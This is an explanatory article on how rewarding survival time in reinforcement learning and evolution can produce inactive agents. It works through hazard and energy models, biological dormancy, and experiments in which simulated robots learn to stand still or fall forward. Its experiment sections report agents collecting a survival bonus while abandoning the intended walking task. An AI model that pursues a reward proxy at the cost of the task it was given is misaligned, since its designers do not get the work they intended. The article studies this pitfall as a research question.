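# Why selection for survival time can produce dormant and inactive learning agents

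## The claim, and what counts as inactivity

A learning agent is a program, or a robot controlled by one, whose behaviour changes with experience. Selection for survival time is any process that favours agents according to how long they last. Designers often select this way by rewarding agents for staying alive. A simulated robot might earn points for every moment it has not fallen over, or a game-playing program for every moment it has not lost. Evolution, natural or simulated, can also favour whatever lasts longest. The claim is that such selection can produce agents that do very little, because an inactive agent may run fewer risks and use up fewer of the resources it needs to keep going. This resembles dormancy in biology, the resting state in which seeds, spores and hibernating animals survive harsh conditions.

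The claim is false as a general rule. For example, a program that balances a pole will soon drop it if it stops pushing. Whether training favors inactivity depends on what the objective rewards, what dangers the environment contains and how the training works, so it helps to state the claim as an argument and examine what each step requires.

### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, describes the standard setup. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's state and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and finds itself in a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. An episode is one run of the agent in its environment,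 from start to termination or time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards, and the goal is to learn the policy with the highest average return.

Many designers also apply a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step until it arrives. A reward of 1 at every step forever then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99, instead of infinity. A discount factor of 0.9 can also stand for a 10% chance of never reaching the next step, as Gao explains in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (2021). The hazard is the probability of death or termination on the next step. An agent under a constant hazard of 1% lasts 100 steps on average, and halving the hazard doubles that.

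An episode may end because of the state the agent has reached (the robot has fallen) or because a clock has run out. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a standard software library for reinforcement learning, calls the first kind of ending "termination" and the second "truncation". After a termination no more reward can come, so the learning algorithm values the future at zero. After a truncation the agent could have carried on, so the algorithm uses its own estimate of the rewards that would have followed. Take an agent that earns 1 per step, never fails, and is ten steps short of the limit, with γ at 0.99. Its future is worth about 9.6 if the algorithm treats the limit as a termination and 100 if it treats the limit as a truncation, so the agent has far more to lose by dying now in the second case. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also points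 out that an agent whose objective stops at the limit can learn to take more risks as the limit approaches.

A survival bonus is a constant positive reward for every step on which the episode has not ended. It can only influence learning where behaviour affects when the episode ends. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) contrasts HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with four other simulated robots: Ant, Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid. HalfCheetah stops only at the time limit, which is 1,000 steps by default, while the other four can also reach a natural terminal condition before then. A bonus of 1 per step would give every HalfCheetah policy the same 1,000 points and so favour none of them, but for the other four it would reward any behaviour that makes the episode last longer.

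Selection can work on one policy or on many. A reinforcement learning algorithm usually adjusts a single policy. *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moazami and Doerschuk, 2020) describes the common version, in which the policy depends on a list of numerical parameters and the algorithm repeatedly shifts them a little in the direction that raises the expected return. An evolutionary process keeps a population of policies, copies some of them, usually with small random changes, and drops others. The population changes because some policies leave more copies than others, even if no single policy improves. A long life helps a policy only to the extent that living longer leads to more copies.

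### The argument

With these terms the claim becomes an argument with five premises.

1. The objective pays for time alive.
2. A less active state with a lower hazard is available.
3. The agent can sustain that state.
4. Nothing else in the objective outweighs the gain.
5. Training can find the inactive policy and will not leave it.

Therefore selection favours an inactive policy.

An objective can reward time alive without containing a survival bonus. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives two ways of scoring an agent that pushes a cart along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. With a reward of +1 for every step without failure, the return is the number of steps until the pole falls. With a reward of −1 on failure and zero otherwise, discounting also favours keeping the pole up longer, because later failures are penalised less. At γ = 0.99, a failure 100 steps away lowers the return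 by about 0.37. In *On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016), the whole objective is to maximise the probability of being alive at every one of T steps. Along any one course of events, that probability is a product of per-step survival probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Rewarding the agent at each step with the logarithm of its survival probability therefore turns survival into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, although the agent then maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of the original objective.

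The sign of the reward matters a great deal when episodes can end. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ) and does not change their ranking. In a task with episodes, the constant is added more times in longer episodes. If an agent receives −1 for each step until it escapes a maze, it learns to escape quickly. If 2 is added to the reward for every step, the best policy is never to leave. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves the general version for an idealised agent that knows the true probabilities of its environment, with death given a value of zero. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If they are always negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one exists. The premise about reward therefore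 depends on how the rewards a living agent continues to receive compare with the value of termination. Yoshida's logarithmic reward is never positive, but it works because the sum in the derivation runs over a fixed number of steps whether or not the agent has died. If the sum stopped at death, dying early would give the highest total.

Rest can be safe without being safer than work. The textbook chapter by Sutton and Barto describes a battery-powered robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its charge is either high or low. The robot can search for cans, which may run the battery down, or wait for someone to bring it one, which uses no charge in the model. At low charge it can also go home and recharge. If the battery runs flat during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. If the designer instead rewarded only steps without a flat battery, always waiting would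 be a perfect policy. But so would searching at high charge and recharging at low charge, because in this model a search that begins at high charge never flattens the battery. Selection for survival would therefore not favour waiting over this policy, even though waiting is safer than searching at low charge.

Once cans count again, the premise that nothing outweighs the gain matters. Suppose a search leaves the charge high nine times out of ten. The careful worker then makes ten searches on average for every recharge, and in the long run collects more than the idle robot if searching brings in over 10% more cans per step than waiting does. With a poorer battery, the margin would have to be larger.

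The premise about sustaining the state fails in Yoshida's own test environment. The agent moves around a grid of nine squares, where it can eat. Its battery, on a scale from 0 to 100, loses one point at every step whatever the agent does, and eating the right object restores five. The chance of surviving each step is exp(−(E − 60)²/1000) at a charge of E, so it is highest at 60 and falls on both sides. An agent that starts at 60 and never eats reaches zero after 60 steps, when its chance of surviving the next step has dropped from 100% to about 3%.

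Training can produce an inactive policy for two reasons. The policy may be the best one under the objective as written, or it may be a local optimum, which no small change improves although a quite different policy would score higher. Suppose a simulated walker earns 1 per step for staying upright and 2 more per step for brisk forward motion, in episodes of at most 1,000 steps. A skilled walker earns 3,000 and a robot that stands on the spot earns 1,000. A beginner that lurches forward and falls after 20 steps earns at most 60. If every small departure from standing looks like the beginner's attempt, an algorithm that moves in the direction of improvement will stay with standing. Here something in the objective does outweigh the gain from inactivity, and the fourth premise holds only for the policies within reach. More thorough training can get a robot out of a local optimum, but if standing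 still is the best policy, more thorough training will find it more reliably.

### A grid world with two exits

*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook of artificial intelligence, gives a small example that shows the effect of a positive reward per step by itself. The world is a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall in one square and two exits, worth +1 and −1, at the right-hand edge. The agent can move up, down, left or right. It goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If it bumps into a wall, it stays where it is. Every square other than the exits yields the same reward, R, and the best policy depends on R.

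| Reward per step (R) | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Heads for the nearest exit, even the one worth −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Takes the shortest route to +1 and accepts the risk of slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Takes a longer, safer route to +1 where the short one passes close to −1 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Takes no risk at all, and beside the −1 exit pushes against a wall until it slips clear |
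| Above 0 | Avoids both exits for ever |

Changing only the size and sign of the constant R takes the agent from rushing to leave, even through the bad exit, to never leaving. When R is positive, the agent avoids the good exit as well as the bad one, because a single reward of +1 is worth less than an endless stream of small rewards. With a discount factor below 1, that stream would have a finite total, and a small enough R would no longer keep the agent from the +1 exit.

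The agent need not stay still, though. Only three squares are next to an exit, and in each of those only one direction is safe. In the other six, as Gao notes of the same world, any direction will do. Six squares with four choices each make 4⁶, or 4,096, equally good policies. Some of them pace the left side of the grid endlessly, while others press into a corner and hardly move. All of them abandon the task of reaching the +1 exit, so the example is good evidence that rewarding time alive can displace a task. It is weak evidence that this produces dormancy, because movement would also have to reduce reward or add risk. Even a tiny penalty for each change of square would break the tie in favour of the policies that press into a corner.

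### Inactivity and dormancy

Inactivity is behaviour that has little effect on the environment and makes no progress on the intended task. Both conditions are necessary. A thermostat in a room at the right temperature does nothing for hours but is still performing its task, and a robot that races in circles instead of delivering a parcel makes no progress but is not inactive. One can test the first condition by comparing the environment with how it would have been without the agent. The second requires a measure of task progress that is separate from the reward, because a robot can earn a survival bonus by standing still. Organisms have no designer and therefore no intended task, so in biology growth and reproduction are used instead.

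Dormancy is a narrower term for a reversible inactive state that needs few resources to maintain and usually gives better protection than the active state. Biologists define it through metabolism, the chemistry that keeps an organism running. Lennon, den Hollander and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of seed banks and the emergence of complexity from dormancy*, describe it as a reversible state of reduced metabolic activity in which individuals remain viable but do not reproduce. *A Game of Life with dormancy* adds that they can resume growth when conditions improve. Webster and Lennon (2025), in *Dormancy in the origin, evolution and persistence of life on Earth*, propose a more abstract definition intended to fit molecules and cancer cells too. Their "agent" is any component of a complex system that interacts with its surroundings and with other components. It can be dormant if it has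 different states of activity, can pass between them, and has some protection from decay in the less active one. Under their definition, an agent may be partly active and partly protected.

Webster and Lennon make protection a requirement of dormancy, but the definition used here says "usually" because the evidence is mixed. Models tend to give dormant individuals a much lower death rate than active ones, which Lennon and colleagues consider reasonable for many groups of organisms but not for all. The argument about survival depends on this protection. A reversible, low-energy resting state that was as dangerous as activity would still be dormancy, but selection for survival time would not favour it unless the energy saved prolonged life.

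Several other conditions look like inactivity from outside. Death is the easiest of these to define, and also the easiest to confuse with dormancy. Martin and colleagues define an agent as dead when the environment stops sending it any input, after which it can take no further action. They prove that, for an agent that maximises its return, this is equivalent to entering a state with zero reward that it can never leave. A dormant agent still has a next step, its policy can still respond to input, and it still has some risk of dying, however low. Brief observation is not always enough to distinguish the two, because the difference lies in what would happen under other conditions.

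Waiting is harder to classify, because a good policy may include a lot of it. Moazami and Doerschuk point out that in the video game Pong, once the paddle has returned the ball, no action makes any difference for many steps. An agent that holds still while the ball crosses the screen and moves when it comes back is playing well. Inactivity is therefore a property of a policy over an episode, or a long stretch of one, and motionless steps alone are weak evidence of it. A better test is to supply the signal the agent may be waiting for and see whether it acts. Dormancy can itself be a way of waiting. Many organisms enter and leave it in response to cues such as day length or temperature, while others switch at random. An organism that sleeps through winter and grows in spring has a policy that is active overall.

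A null action, one that sends no command, is neither necessary nor sufficient for inactivity. The grid-world agent has no null action, yet when it presses into a corner it barely moves, even though it issues a movement command at every step. A two-legged robot that cuts the power to its motors falls down, so a null action can change its situation considerably.

Finally, an agent may do nothing useful because it has not learned anything. Sutton and Barto set an exercise about a robot in a maze that receives +1 for escaping and zero at all other times, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement. An escape after 10,000 steps scores the same as an escape after 10, so the objective favours neither fast nor slow escapes. The argument for inactivity concerns policies that selection favours. To show that it applies, one would have to find that the inactive policy outscores nearby alternatives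 and that training returns to it after a disturbance. An untrained network whose outputs happen to be close to zero may look just as idle without meeting either condition.

### Hard cases

A walking robot that uses its motors to stand in place is inactive but not dormant. It leaves its surroundings alone and makes no progress on walking, but its motors draw power constantly and one bad correction would make it fall. Lying flat would be closer to dormancy, because it uses little power and carries little risk of falling. But if the designer ends the episode when the robot's body drops too low, lying flat counts as death. The designer therefore partly decides which resting states are safe in a simulation.

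The pole-balancing agent must act constantly to survive. The episode in the version that Moazami and Doerschuk describe fails when the pole leans 15 degrees or the cart strays 2.4 units from the centre. A skilled controller may hold both almost motionless, but it is active by the definition because it is succeeding at the intended task of balancing. Someone who looked only at its effect on the environment might call it inactive. The argument for inactivity fails here at the second premise because leaving the cart alone, the less active state, has a higher hazard when an upright pole is unstable.

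A viable seed in dry soil meets every part of the definition of dormancy. It does not grow, needs little energy to maintain itself, has a coat and can resume growth. Seeds that stay dormant even in good growing conditions also meet the definition, although they look like failures when judged by a single season.

A crashed program also does nothing and uses few resources, but it cannot resume, so it is dead by Martin and colleagues' definition. If a supervisor restarts it from the beginning, that is a new episode. A program that had saved its state and could resume from there on a signal would be closer to the seed, which also depends on something external, such as rain, to become active again. Measuring survival by elapsed time can fail to distinguish dormancy from death. Suppose the environment ends an episode only when the robot falls, and the control program crashes while the robot is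 sitting safely on the floor. The episode runs to its time limit, the survival bonus keeps accumulating, and the dead program receives the same score as a dormant one.

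## When resting lengthens life: hazard, energy and time horizon

The argument assumes that a less active state carries a lower hazard and that the agent can sustain that state. A small model shows how much lower the hazard must be, and how little energy resting must use, for rest to lengthen life. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any particular robot or animal.

### Constant hazards and impatience

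If an agent has the same probability h of dying on each step, called its hazard, it survives 1/h steps on average. With a hazard of 0.001 when resting and 0.01 when acting, an agent that always rests lasts 1,000 steps on average, and one that always acts lasts 100. An agent that scores only by staying alive should therefore rest, whether or not future steps are discounted.

The ranking can change once acting pays something extra. Let every step alive earn a survival bonus b, and let every active step earn a task reward r on top. The agent is still alive after t steps with probability (1 − h)^t, and the discount factor multiplies a reward at that distance by γ^t. The bonuses therefore add up to

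b + bγ(1 − h) + bγ²(1 − h)² + … = b / (1 − γ(1 − h)).

For the active agent, b + r replaces b. If b is 1 and there is no discounting, resting is worth 1,000 and acting is worth 100 × (1 + r), so resting is worth more as long as r is below 9.

| Discount factor γ | Value of resting | Value of acting if r = 0 | Resting wins if r is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 1,000 | 100 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 91 | 50 | 0.81 |
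| 0.9 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 0.08 |

Discounting future rewards quickly weakens the case for resting. Discounting by γ is equivalent to adding a 1 − γ risk of dying at each step, and *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that this holds for every policy. At γ = 0.99, the resting agent faces an effective hazard of about 1.1% and the active agent one of about 2%. Resting removes nine tenths of the risk from acting but none of the risk from discounting, so the ratio between the two hazards falls from 10 to 1.8. At γ = 0.9 the ratio is only 1.08, and a very small task reward outweighs the benefit of resting.

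Real dangers that the agent cannot influence have the same effect. If the machine has a 1% chance of being switched off at each step, whatever it is doing, the threshold for r falls from 9 to 0.81 even without discounting. A time limit works similarly if nothing after it counts towards the score. The threshold is about 5.3 with a limit of 1,000 steps, 0.5 with 100 steps and 0.04 with 10. Rest is most attractive when the agent is patient, episodes are long and most of the risk comes from the agent's own behaviour.

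A single discount factor corresponds to a background hazard of known size. Fedus and colleagues, building on earlier work by Sozou, also treat the case where the hazard is unknown. If each episode's hazard is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean k, the probability of surviving t steps is 1/(1 + kt). In the long run, this probability falls more slowly than it would under a constant hazard, because the agents that have lasted a long time are mostly those with a low hazard. In the example of resting and acting, an unknown background hazard with a mean of 1% puts the threshold for r at about 2.4, three times the threshold for a known hazard of 1%. Uncertainty about the hazard strengthens the case for rest because some of the possible environments are very safe, and in those a careful agent has a long future to protect.

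Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove an identity for the effect of a survival bonus, a constant added to every reward. The bonus raises the return, scaled by 1 − γ, by that constant times the probability that the agent is still alive at a randomly drawn future step, where each step is γ times as likely to be drawn as the one before. At γ = 0.99, that probability is about 91% for the resting agent and 50% for the active one. At γ = 0.9, it is 99% against 92%, so the bonus gives resting only a small advantage.

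The same identity shows that a reward can include an unintended survival bonus. Milosevic and colleagues train simulated walkers with a reward of 1 minus a penalty for effort. The 1 rewards survival wherever episodes can end early, or where a violation cuts off later reward, as in their method. A reward of this form favours rest, unless something else in the task requires movement, because the 1 rewards lasting longer and the penalty discourages exertion.

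### Measured hazards

In *Hibernation is associated with increased survival*, Turbill, Bieber and Ruf (2011) collected survival estimates for 19 species of hibernating mammal in the wild. Adults had a 0.970 probability of surviving an average month of hibernation and a 0.845 probability of surviving an average month of the active season, so their risk of dying was about five times as high when they were active. Turbill and colleagues attribute most of the difference to predators. A hibernating animal lies hidden and motionless for weeks, and its cold body gives off little scent. Edible dormice sometimes go dormant even in summer, in years when most of them skip breeding. They may do this to avoid owls, since a lack of energy does not explain it.

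The fivefold difference probably overstates what an animal gains by lying still, because rest and season change together. If an animal never hibernated and faced the active-season hazard all year, it would have about a 13% chance of surviving twelve months, compared with about 35% for one that hibernated for seven of them. Turbill and colleagues found a much smaller gap between actual species, with annual survival only about 15% higher in hibernators than in other mammals of the same weight. Some of the danger of the active season may come from breeding, or from whatever makes hibernation worthwhile for those species.

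At a monthly hazard of 3%, a hibernator would live for another 33 months on average if it never had to wake, but even the small species with the best fat stores can stay dormant for only about a year.

### The cost of staying alive

Suppose each agent in the model also has a store of 100 units of energy and dies when it is empty. An active agent that earns exactly as much energy as it spends still lasts 100 steps on average. A resting agent earns nothing. If rest burns 0.5 units per step, the store lasts 200 steps, and the average lifetime is (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰)/0.001, or about 181 steps. Resting agents still live longer than active ones, but their advantage has shrunk from tenfold to less than twofold, and 82% of them now starve. If rest burns 1 unit per step, their average lifetime falls to about 95 steps, which is shorter than that of active agents. The average lifetimes are equal when rest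 burns about 0.95 units per step.

An agent can also alternate between resting and foraging. Suppose that foraging carries the active hazard of 0.01 and brings in 4 units of energy per step, net of the energy it uses. If resting uses 0.5 units per step, an agent that forages on one step in nine gains 4 units and loses 8 × 0.5 = 4, so its energy stays level over each cycle. Its average hazard is (0.01 + 8 × 0.001)/9 = 0.002 per step, so it lasts about 500 steps, far longer than it would by always resting or always being active.

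| Energy burned per step of rest | Average life if always resting | Share of steps spent foraging to balance the budget | Average life on a balanced budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 632 | 2.4% | 820 |
| 0.5 | 181 | 11% | 500 |
| 1 | 95 | 20% | 357 |
| 4 | 25 | 50% | 182 |

When an agent uses energy even at rest, it is predicted to do the least activity that replaces the energy it uses, rather than none. How active it must be depends on the ratio of the energy it uses at rest to the energy it gains by foraging. An agent that uses 0.1 at rest hardly ever moves, while one that uses 4 forages half the time, even though selection still favours only survival.

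Suppose we add a task reward to this version and foraging is the rewarded task, so each foraging step earns r as well as the bonus of 1. An agent that forages on a fraction f of its steps earns an average of 1 + fr per step and has a hazard of 0.001 + 0.009f. Without discounting, its return is (1 + fr)/(0.001 + 0.009f), which falls as f grows if r is below 9 and rises if r is above 9. This is the same threshold as before. The agent should forage as little as the budget allows when r is below 9 and on every step when r is above 9, and an intermediate amount is never best.

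In short episodes, an agent may not need to forage. If it starts with 100 units of energy and burns 0.5 per step at rest, it can rest for 200 steps without starving. In a 200-step episode, an agent that always rests has an 82% chance of surviving to the end, compared with 67% for one that forages on every ninth step. A designer who gives an agent a metabolism to make it active must also make episodes run longer than the initial energy store lasts.

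An energy budget can force an agent out of its shelter. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) put a simulated mouse in a grid with a pursuing cat, a home that the cat could not enter, and one source of food outside it. The mouse earned 1 for every step it stayed alive, and it lost one unit of energy on every step, even if it stood still. It spent much of its time near the food and repeatedly led the cat around an obstacle to leave the food unguarded. About 90% of these circuits went clockwise, whereas a second mouse, rewarded for varied behaviour, went both ways about equally often. The mouse rewarded for survival was therefore active, but it mostly repeated one way of staying fed.

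An agent may not rest even when resting uses little energy. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five language models a supply of energy. The models used energy for every token (a word or piece of a word) they generated, gained 200 to 800 units by answering exam questions correctly, and dropped out when they had no energy left. They could also idle, which used a fixed 10 units. When each model competed for its own energy, the three smaller ones gained more than they used and lasted all 30 rounds. The two larger ones gained only 55% and 38% of what they used. On those figures they should have idled most of the time, but they idled in only 10% and 14% of their decisions and lasted 14.0 and 5.2 rounds on average.

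The experiment is weak evidence against the model. Nobody had trained or selected these agents for survival, and they were instructed to maximise energy as well as to stay active. Idling also used more energy than the flat amount deducted for it, because each agent still lost energy for the tokens it used in discussing and choosing what to do. An agent that deliberates at length before resting may therefore save little energy. When Hansen and colleagues removed the discussion, the two larger models lasted 27.2 and 15.6 rounds.

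### What a balanced budget leaves out

The figure of 500 steps comes from a steady-state approximation, which treats energy intake and use as smooth averages. It leaves out the agent's initial energy store. If food were completely reliable, the agent could rest for the first 200 steps and start foraging only when the store was nearly empty, which would raise its average lifetime to about 590 steps. The approximation also leaves out bad luck in foraging, which would make that plan very dangerous.

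*Fatness and fitness* (Higginson, McNamara and Houston, 2016) solves a more realistic model of an animal that minimises its death rate by choosing between foraging and resting. In the main example, resting is perfectly safe and a foraging animal finds food on 40% of steps. The chance of finding no food is 0.6% over ten steps of foraging and about 1 in 27,000 over twenty, so a modest reserve removes most of the danger of starving. A large reserve has drawbacks. Heavier animals burn more energy and escape predators less easily, so an animal with full reserves is three times as likely to be killed as one with none.

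Under the best policy, the animal forages when its reserves are at or below a threshold of 19 units and otherwise rests. If foraging becomes more dangerous, the threshold falls, and the animal accepts a greater risk of starvation to spend less time exposed to predators. Setting the threshold too low is much worse than setting it too high, because the risk of starvation rises rapidly as reserves shrink, while the risk of predation rises only gradually as they grow. If there were no risk of a food shortage, the best reserve would be the smallest that keeps the animal alive.

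Few animals that follow the best policy starve. Most die from predation, but the risk of starvation largely determines how much they forage. A low starvation rate among surviving agents may likewise result from good energy management, so it is not evidence that energy has stopped mattering.

Switching between rest and activity can be risky too, for instance when shelter and food are in different places. Higginson and colleagues find that the animal then needs two thresholds. It starts foraging when its reserves fall to the lower one and stops when they reach the upper one. It therefore rests and forages in long bouts, whereas an animal that can switch safely goes back and forth around a single reserve level. The long rests look much more like dormancy.

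A constant income of 4 units also leaves out changes in the food supply over time. *Trust your gut* models a forager that maximises survival while conditions alternate between good and bad. The forager can stop all activity and wait for better times, but whether this works depends on its reserves when conditions turn bad. If animals followed a policy based only on conditions, some would wait until they starved.

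These complications affect how much an agent should rest more than why it should rest. *Costs of Foraging Predispose Animals to Obesity-Related Mortality* assumes for convenience that predators never kill resting animals, but its argument requires only that animals are more likely to die from external causes while foraging than while resting. That condition can fail, notably when activity now lowers the hazard later.

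### A reward built from survival probabilities

A survival bonus rewards the agent after each step it survives. Yoshida's logarithmic reward depends instead on the risk the agent runs at each step. Let p₀, p₁, … be the probabilities of surviving each step, which depend on the agent's state at that step. The true objective is the average of their product over all the trajectories the policy might produce, where a trajectory is one complete sequence of states, observations and actions.

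Taking logarithms would turn a single product into a sum of rewards, but the objective is an average of many products. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

log P(alive for all T steps) ≥ average of (log p₀ + log p₁ + … + log p_{T−1}).

The right-hand side is an ordinary return, with log p as the reward for each step. Yoshida reaches it by a statistical procedure that alternates between two operations. The first looks for a new policy whose trajectories resemble, as closely as possible, those on which the current policy survives, and the second makes that new policy the current one. If both operations are exact, the lower bound never falls. After each round the bound equals the expected sum of the log p rewards, so an algorithm can maximise those rewards directly instead of alternating.

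In the model with constant hazards, the reward is log 0.999, or about −0.001, for a resting step and log 0.99, or about −0.01, for an active step. Over 100 steps, the totals are −0.10 for resting and −1.01 for activity, which correspond to survival probabilities of 90% and 37%. The bound is exact in this case because every trajectory has the same risk.

When trajectories differ in risk, the logarithm makes the agent more cautious than the original objective would. Suppose a steady policy always gives a 50% chance of surviving the episode, while a bold one gives 90% or 20%, depending on a fair coin toss. The bold policy gives a better average chance of survival, 55%. But its average log probability of survival equals that of a constant 42% chance, so the log reward favours the steady policy. If foraging trips vary widely in danger, this bias favours an agent that stays in. An action that led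 to certain death would receive a reward of minus infinity, which no later gain could offset. Yoshida avoids this by assuming that every state leaves some chance of survival.

If the episode ends at death, dying early stops the negative rewards sooner. But a policy can only die early by taking large risks, which bring larger penalties per step. With constant hazards and no discounting, the two effects almost cancel. A resting agent accumulates −1.0005 before it dies and an active one −1.005, although the resting agent lives ten times as long. Discounting restores the difference, with totals of about −0.02 and −0.17 at γ = 0.95. Discounting can therefore create a preference for rest under this reward, whereas it weakens that preference under a survival bonus.

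Yoshida's experiment used that discount factor, and its training episodes ended at death. The agent lives on the three-by-three grid and has the battery that is safest at a charge of 60. One object is food and another is poison, which halves the probability of surviving the step. The agent can move in four directions or eat. It does not know at the start which object is which, and it sees its charge only as one of 20 bands. Each object moves to a new place when the agent eats it, and the poison also moves at random on about one step in a hundred.

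The agent learned with Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that continually updates its estimate of the value of each action in each situation. After every 1,000 training episodes, Yoshida paused learning and tested the agent for another 1,000. An agent choosing at random had a median lifetime of no more than 25 steps, and the learning agent's median rose well above that with training. It also ate more food, its charge at death settled around 60, and the median number of poisonous objects it ate was zero. It had no separate reward for eating, so it learned to look for food only because food improved its chance of survival.

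The result confirms that an agent can learn to survive from this reward. It does not test whether survival favours dormancy, because in this world resting saves no energy compared with other actions and movement itself is not dangerous. Constant rest would be fatal, since the agent needs a meal every five steps on average and has to walk to most of them. Eating as often as possible would also be fatal, because the probability of surviving a step at full charge is only about 20%. The agent learned to regulate its battery charge, with whatever level of activity that required.

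The log reward also assumes that the agent knows its probability of surviving each step. Yoshida suggests that evolution might supply this knowledge to animals. Moazami and Doerschuk have their agent estimate danger from its own failures. When an episode ends in failure, the states just before the failure receive a danger score that shrinks with their distance from the end, and earlier safe states receive zero. The agent then predicts where each action would lead and picks the least dangerous. It learned to balance a pole in fewer steps than several standard algorithms, but Moazami and Doerschuk limit the method to environments that an agent can win by staying alive.

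An agent can also maximise the survival probability itself, without the logarithm. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival, A Clinically Motivated Method For Critically Ill Patients* (2022) does this for treatment decisions in intensive care. It defines the value of an action as the probability that the patient survives the stay if the doctor takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. That probability is the chance of surviving the next step multiplied by the average value one step later, so an algorithm can still work backwards one step at a time. Under this objective, the bold policy in the earlier example would keep its score of 55% and rank first.

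Designers who lack survival probabilities often reward healthy internal states instead. ForageWorld, the simulated environment in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), tracks an agent's health, food, drink and energy. The agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step when all four are above half, and 0.2 less for each one that falls below. Sleep immobilises the agent and gradually restores its energy, but it can sleep only when its energy is below half. If its other three reserves are above half, it still receives 0.3 per step while sleeping. It cannot sleep permanently, because sleep restores its energy, which must be low before it can sleep again.

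## Learning agents that stand still: the experiments

The clearest cases of learned inactivity come from simulated walking robots. Designers often give these robots a reward for moving forward and a survival bonus for every time step until they fall. Some robots have learned to collect the bonus without moving forward.

### Standing still for 5,000 points

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, looked for the simplest learning method that could solve the standard walking tasks. Each of their policies used a table of numbers, rather than a neural network, to convert the robot's current state directly into motor commands. Every number started at zero. In each round, the algorithm drew a set of small random changes to the table, ran the robot with each change added and then with it subtracted, and compared the two scores.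 It then shifted the table in the directions that had scored better, moving further where the difference was larger.

One of the robots, Humanoid, earned 5 points for each step on which it had not fallen, plus points for moving forward, minus a small penalty for effort. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, so a robot that stood still for a full episode earned slightly less than 5,000 points. With survival bonuses in the reward, the search found policies that made the robots stand still for all 1,000 steps.

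Standing was far from the best policy under this objective, because a robot that can walk without falling collects the forward reward as well as the whole bonus. The best Humanoid policy that Mania and colleagues found averaged 11,600 points by the same scoring, or 11.6 per step, of which at most 5 came from the bonus.

Moving from standing to walking is difficult because a robot that is just learning to walk soon falls and scores far less than it would by standing. Even a robot that walked as well as the best one would have to stay up for about 431 steps to match the score from a full episode of standing. Mania and colleagues call the standing policies "likely local optima", because the bonus discourages policies that fall early, and the search has to try such policies before it can discover walking.

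Their measurements fit this account. In each round of Humanoid training, they recorded how widely the scores of the slightly altered policies varied. The spread grew as training went on, because a small change to a high-scoring policy could make the robot fall early and lose most of its points.

The search also summed the points in an episode without discounting, which made the local optimum harder to leave. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing for ever would be worth 500 points, and a robot earning 11.6 points per step would match that by staying up for about 56 steps instead of 431. Discounting therefore reduces both what a learner risks by trying to walk and what it gains by resting.

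Mania and colleagues solved the problem by subtracting the survival bonus from the reward during training. They kept the bonus in the scores they reported so that others could compare results. They suspected that the designers of the tasks had added it to help a different kind of algorithm, which chooses its actions partly at random. This randomness keeps a robot moving whether or not moving increases its reward. The policies in the random search chose their actions without randomness, so they could end up standing completely still.

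Removing the bonus did not eliminate every local optimum. When Mania and colleagues repeated the training from 100 random starting points, some Humanoids learned to hop on one leg, walk backwards or move in a swirling motion. They did not report how many of their earlier runs had ended with the Humanoid standing still, so the experiment shows that a survival bonus can produce inactivity, but not how often it does.

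It also exposed a weakness in how researchers had measured progress. Earlier papers had compared algorithms by how quickly Humanoid reached a score of 2,500 or 5,280. A robot could reach 2,500 by standing for about 500 steps. The higher threshold was only 280 points above the 5,000 a robot could get from the bonus alone over a full episode, and a robot that stood until the last moment and then fell forward would score a little over 5,000. Mania and colleagues used a threshold of 6,000 instead.

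### Bonuses of 0, 1 and 5

Leaving out the survival bonus does not always solve the problem. *Learning to Locomote* reports an experiment with Walker2D, a two-legged robot that can move only forwards, backwards, up and down. The robot trained with a survival bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per step, with ten training runs for each value. It also received a reward for forward speed and penalties for effort, unnecessary collisions and joints close to their limits. All test scores excluded the bonus, so training with a larger one did not automatically produce a higher score.

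| Survival bonus per step | What the robot learned |
|---|---|
| 0 | To fall forward |
| 1 | To walk |
| 5 | To balance without taking a step |

With no bonus, a robot that had not yet learned to walk gained a short burst of forward speed by falling forward, and it lost little when the episode ended because it could not yet do anything useful while upright. A bonus of 1 made staying upright worthwhile from the start, and the robot could then discover that stepping forward earned more reward. With a bonus of 5, falling lost the robot so much reward that it never discovered this.

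The larger bonus meant that a walker had to last longer to match the total reward from standing, although standing was still not the best policy, for the same reason as with Humanoid. Suppose walking adds 1.5 points per step to the bonus. With a bonus of 1, a walker gets 2.5 points per step and needs to last 400 steps to match 1,000 steps of standing. With a bonus of 5, it gets 6.5 points per step and needs to last 769 steps. A robot that is still learning may manage 400 steps long before it manages 769.

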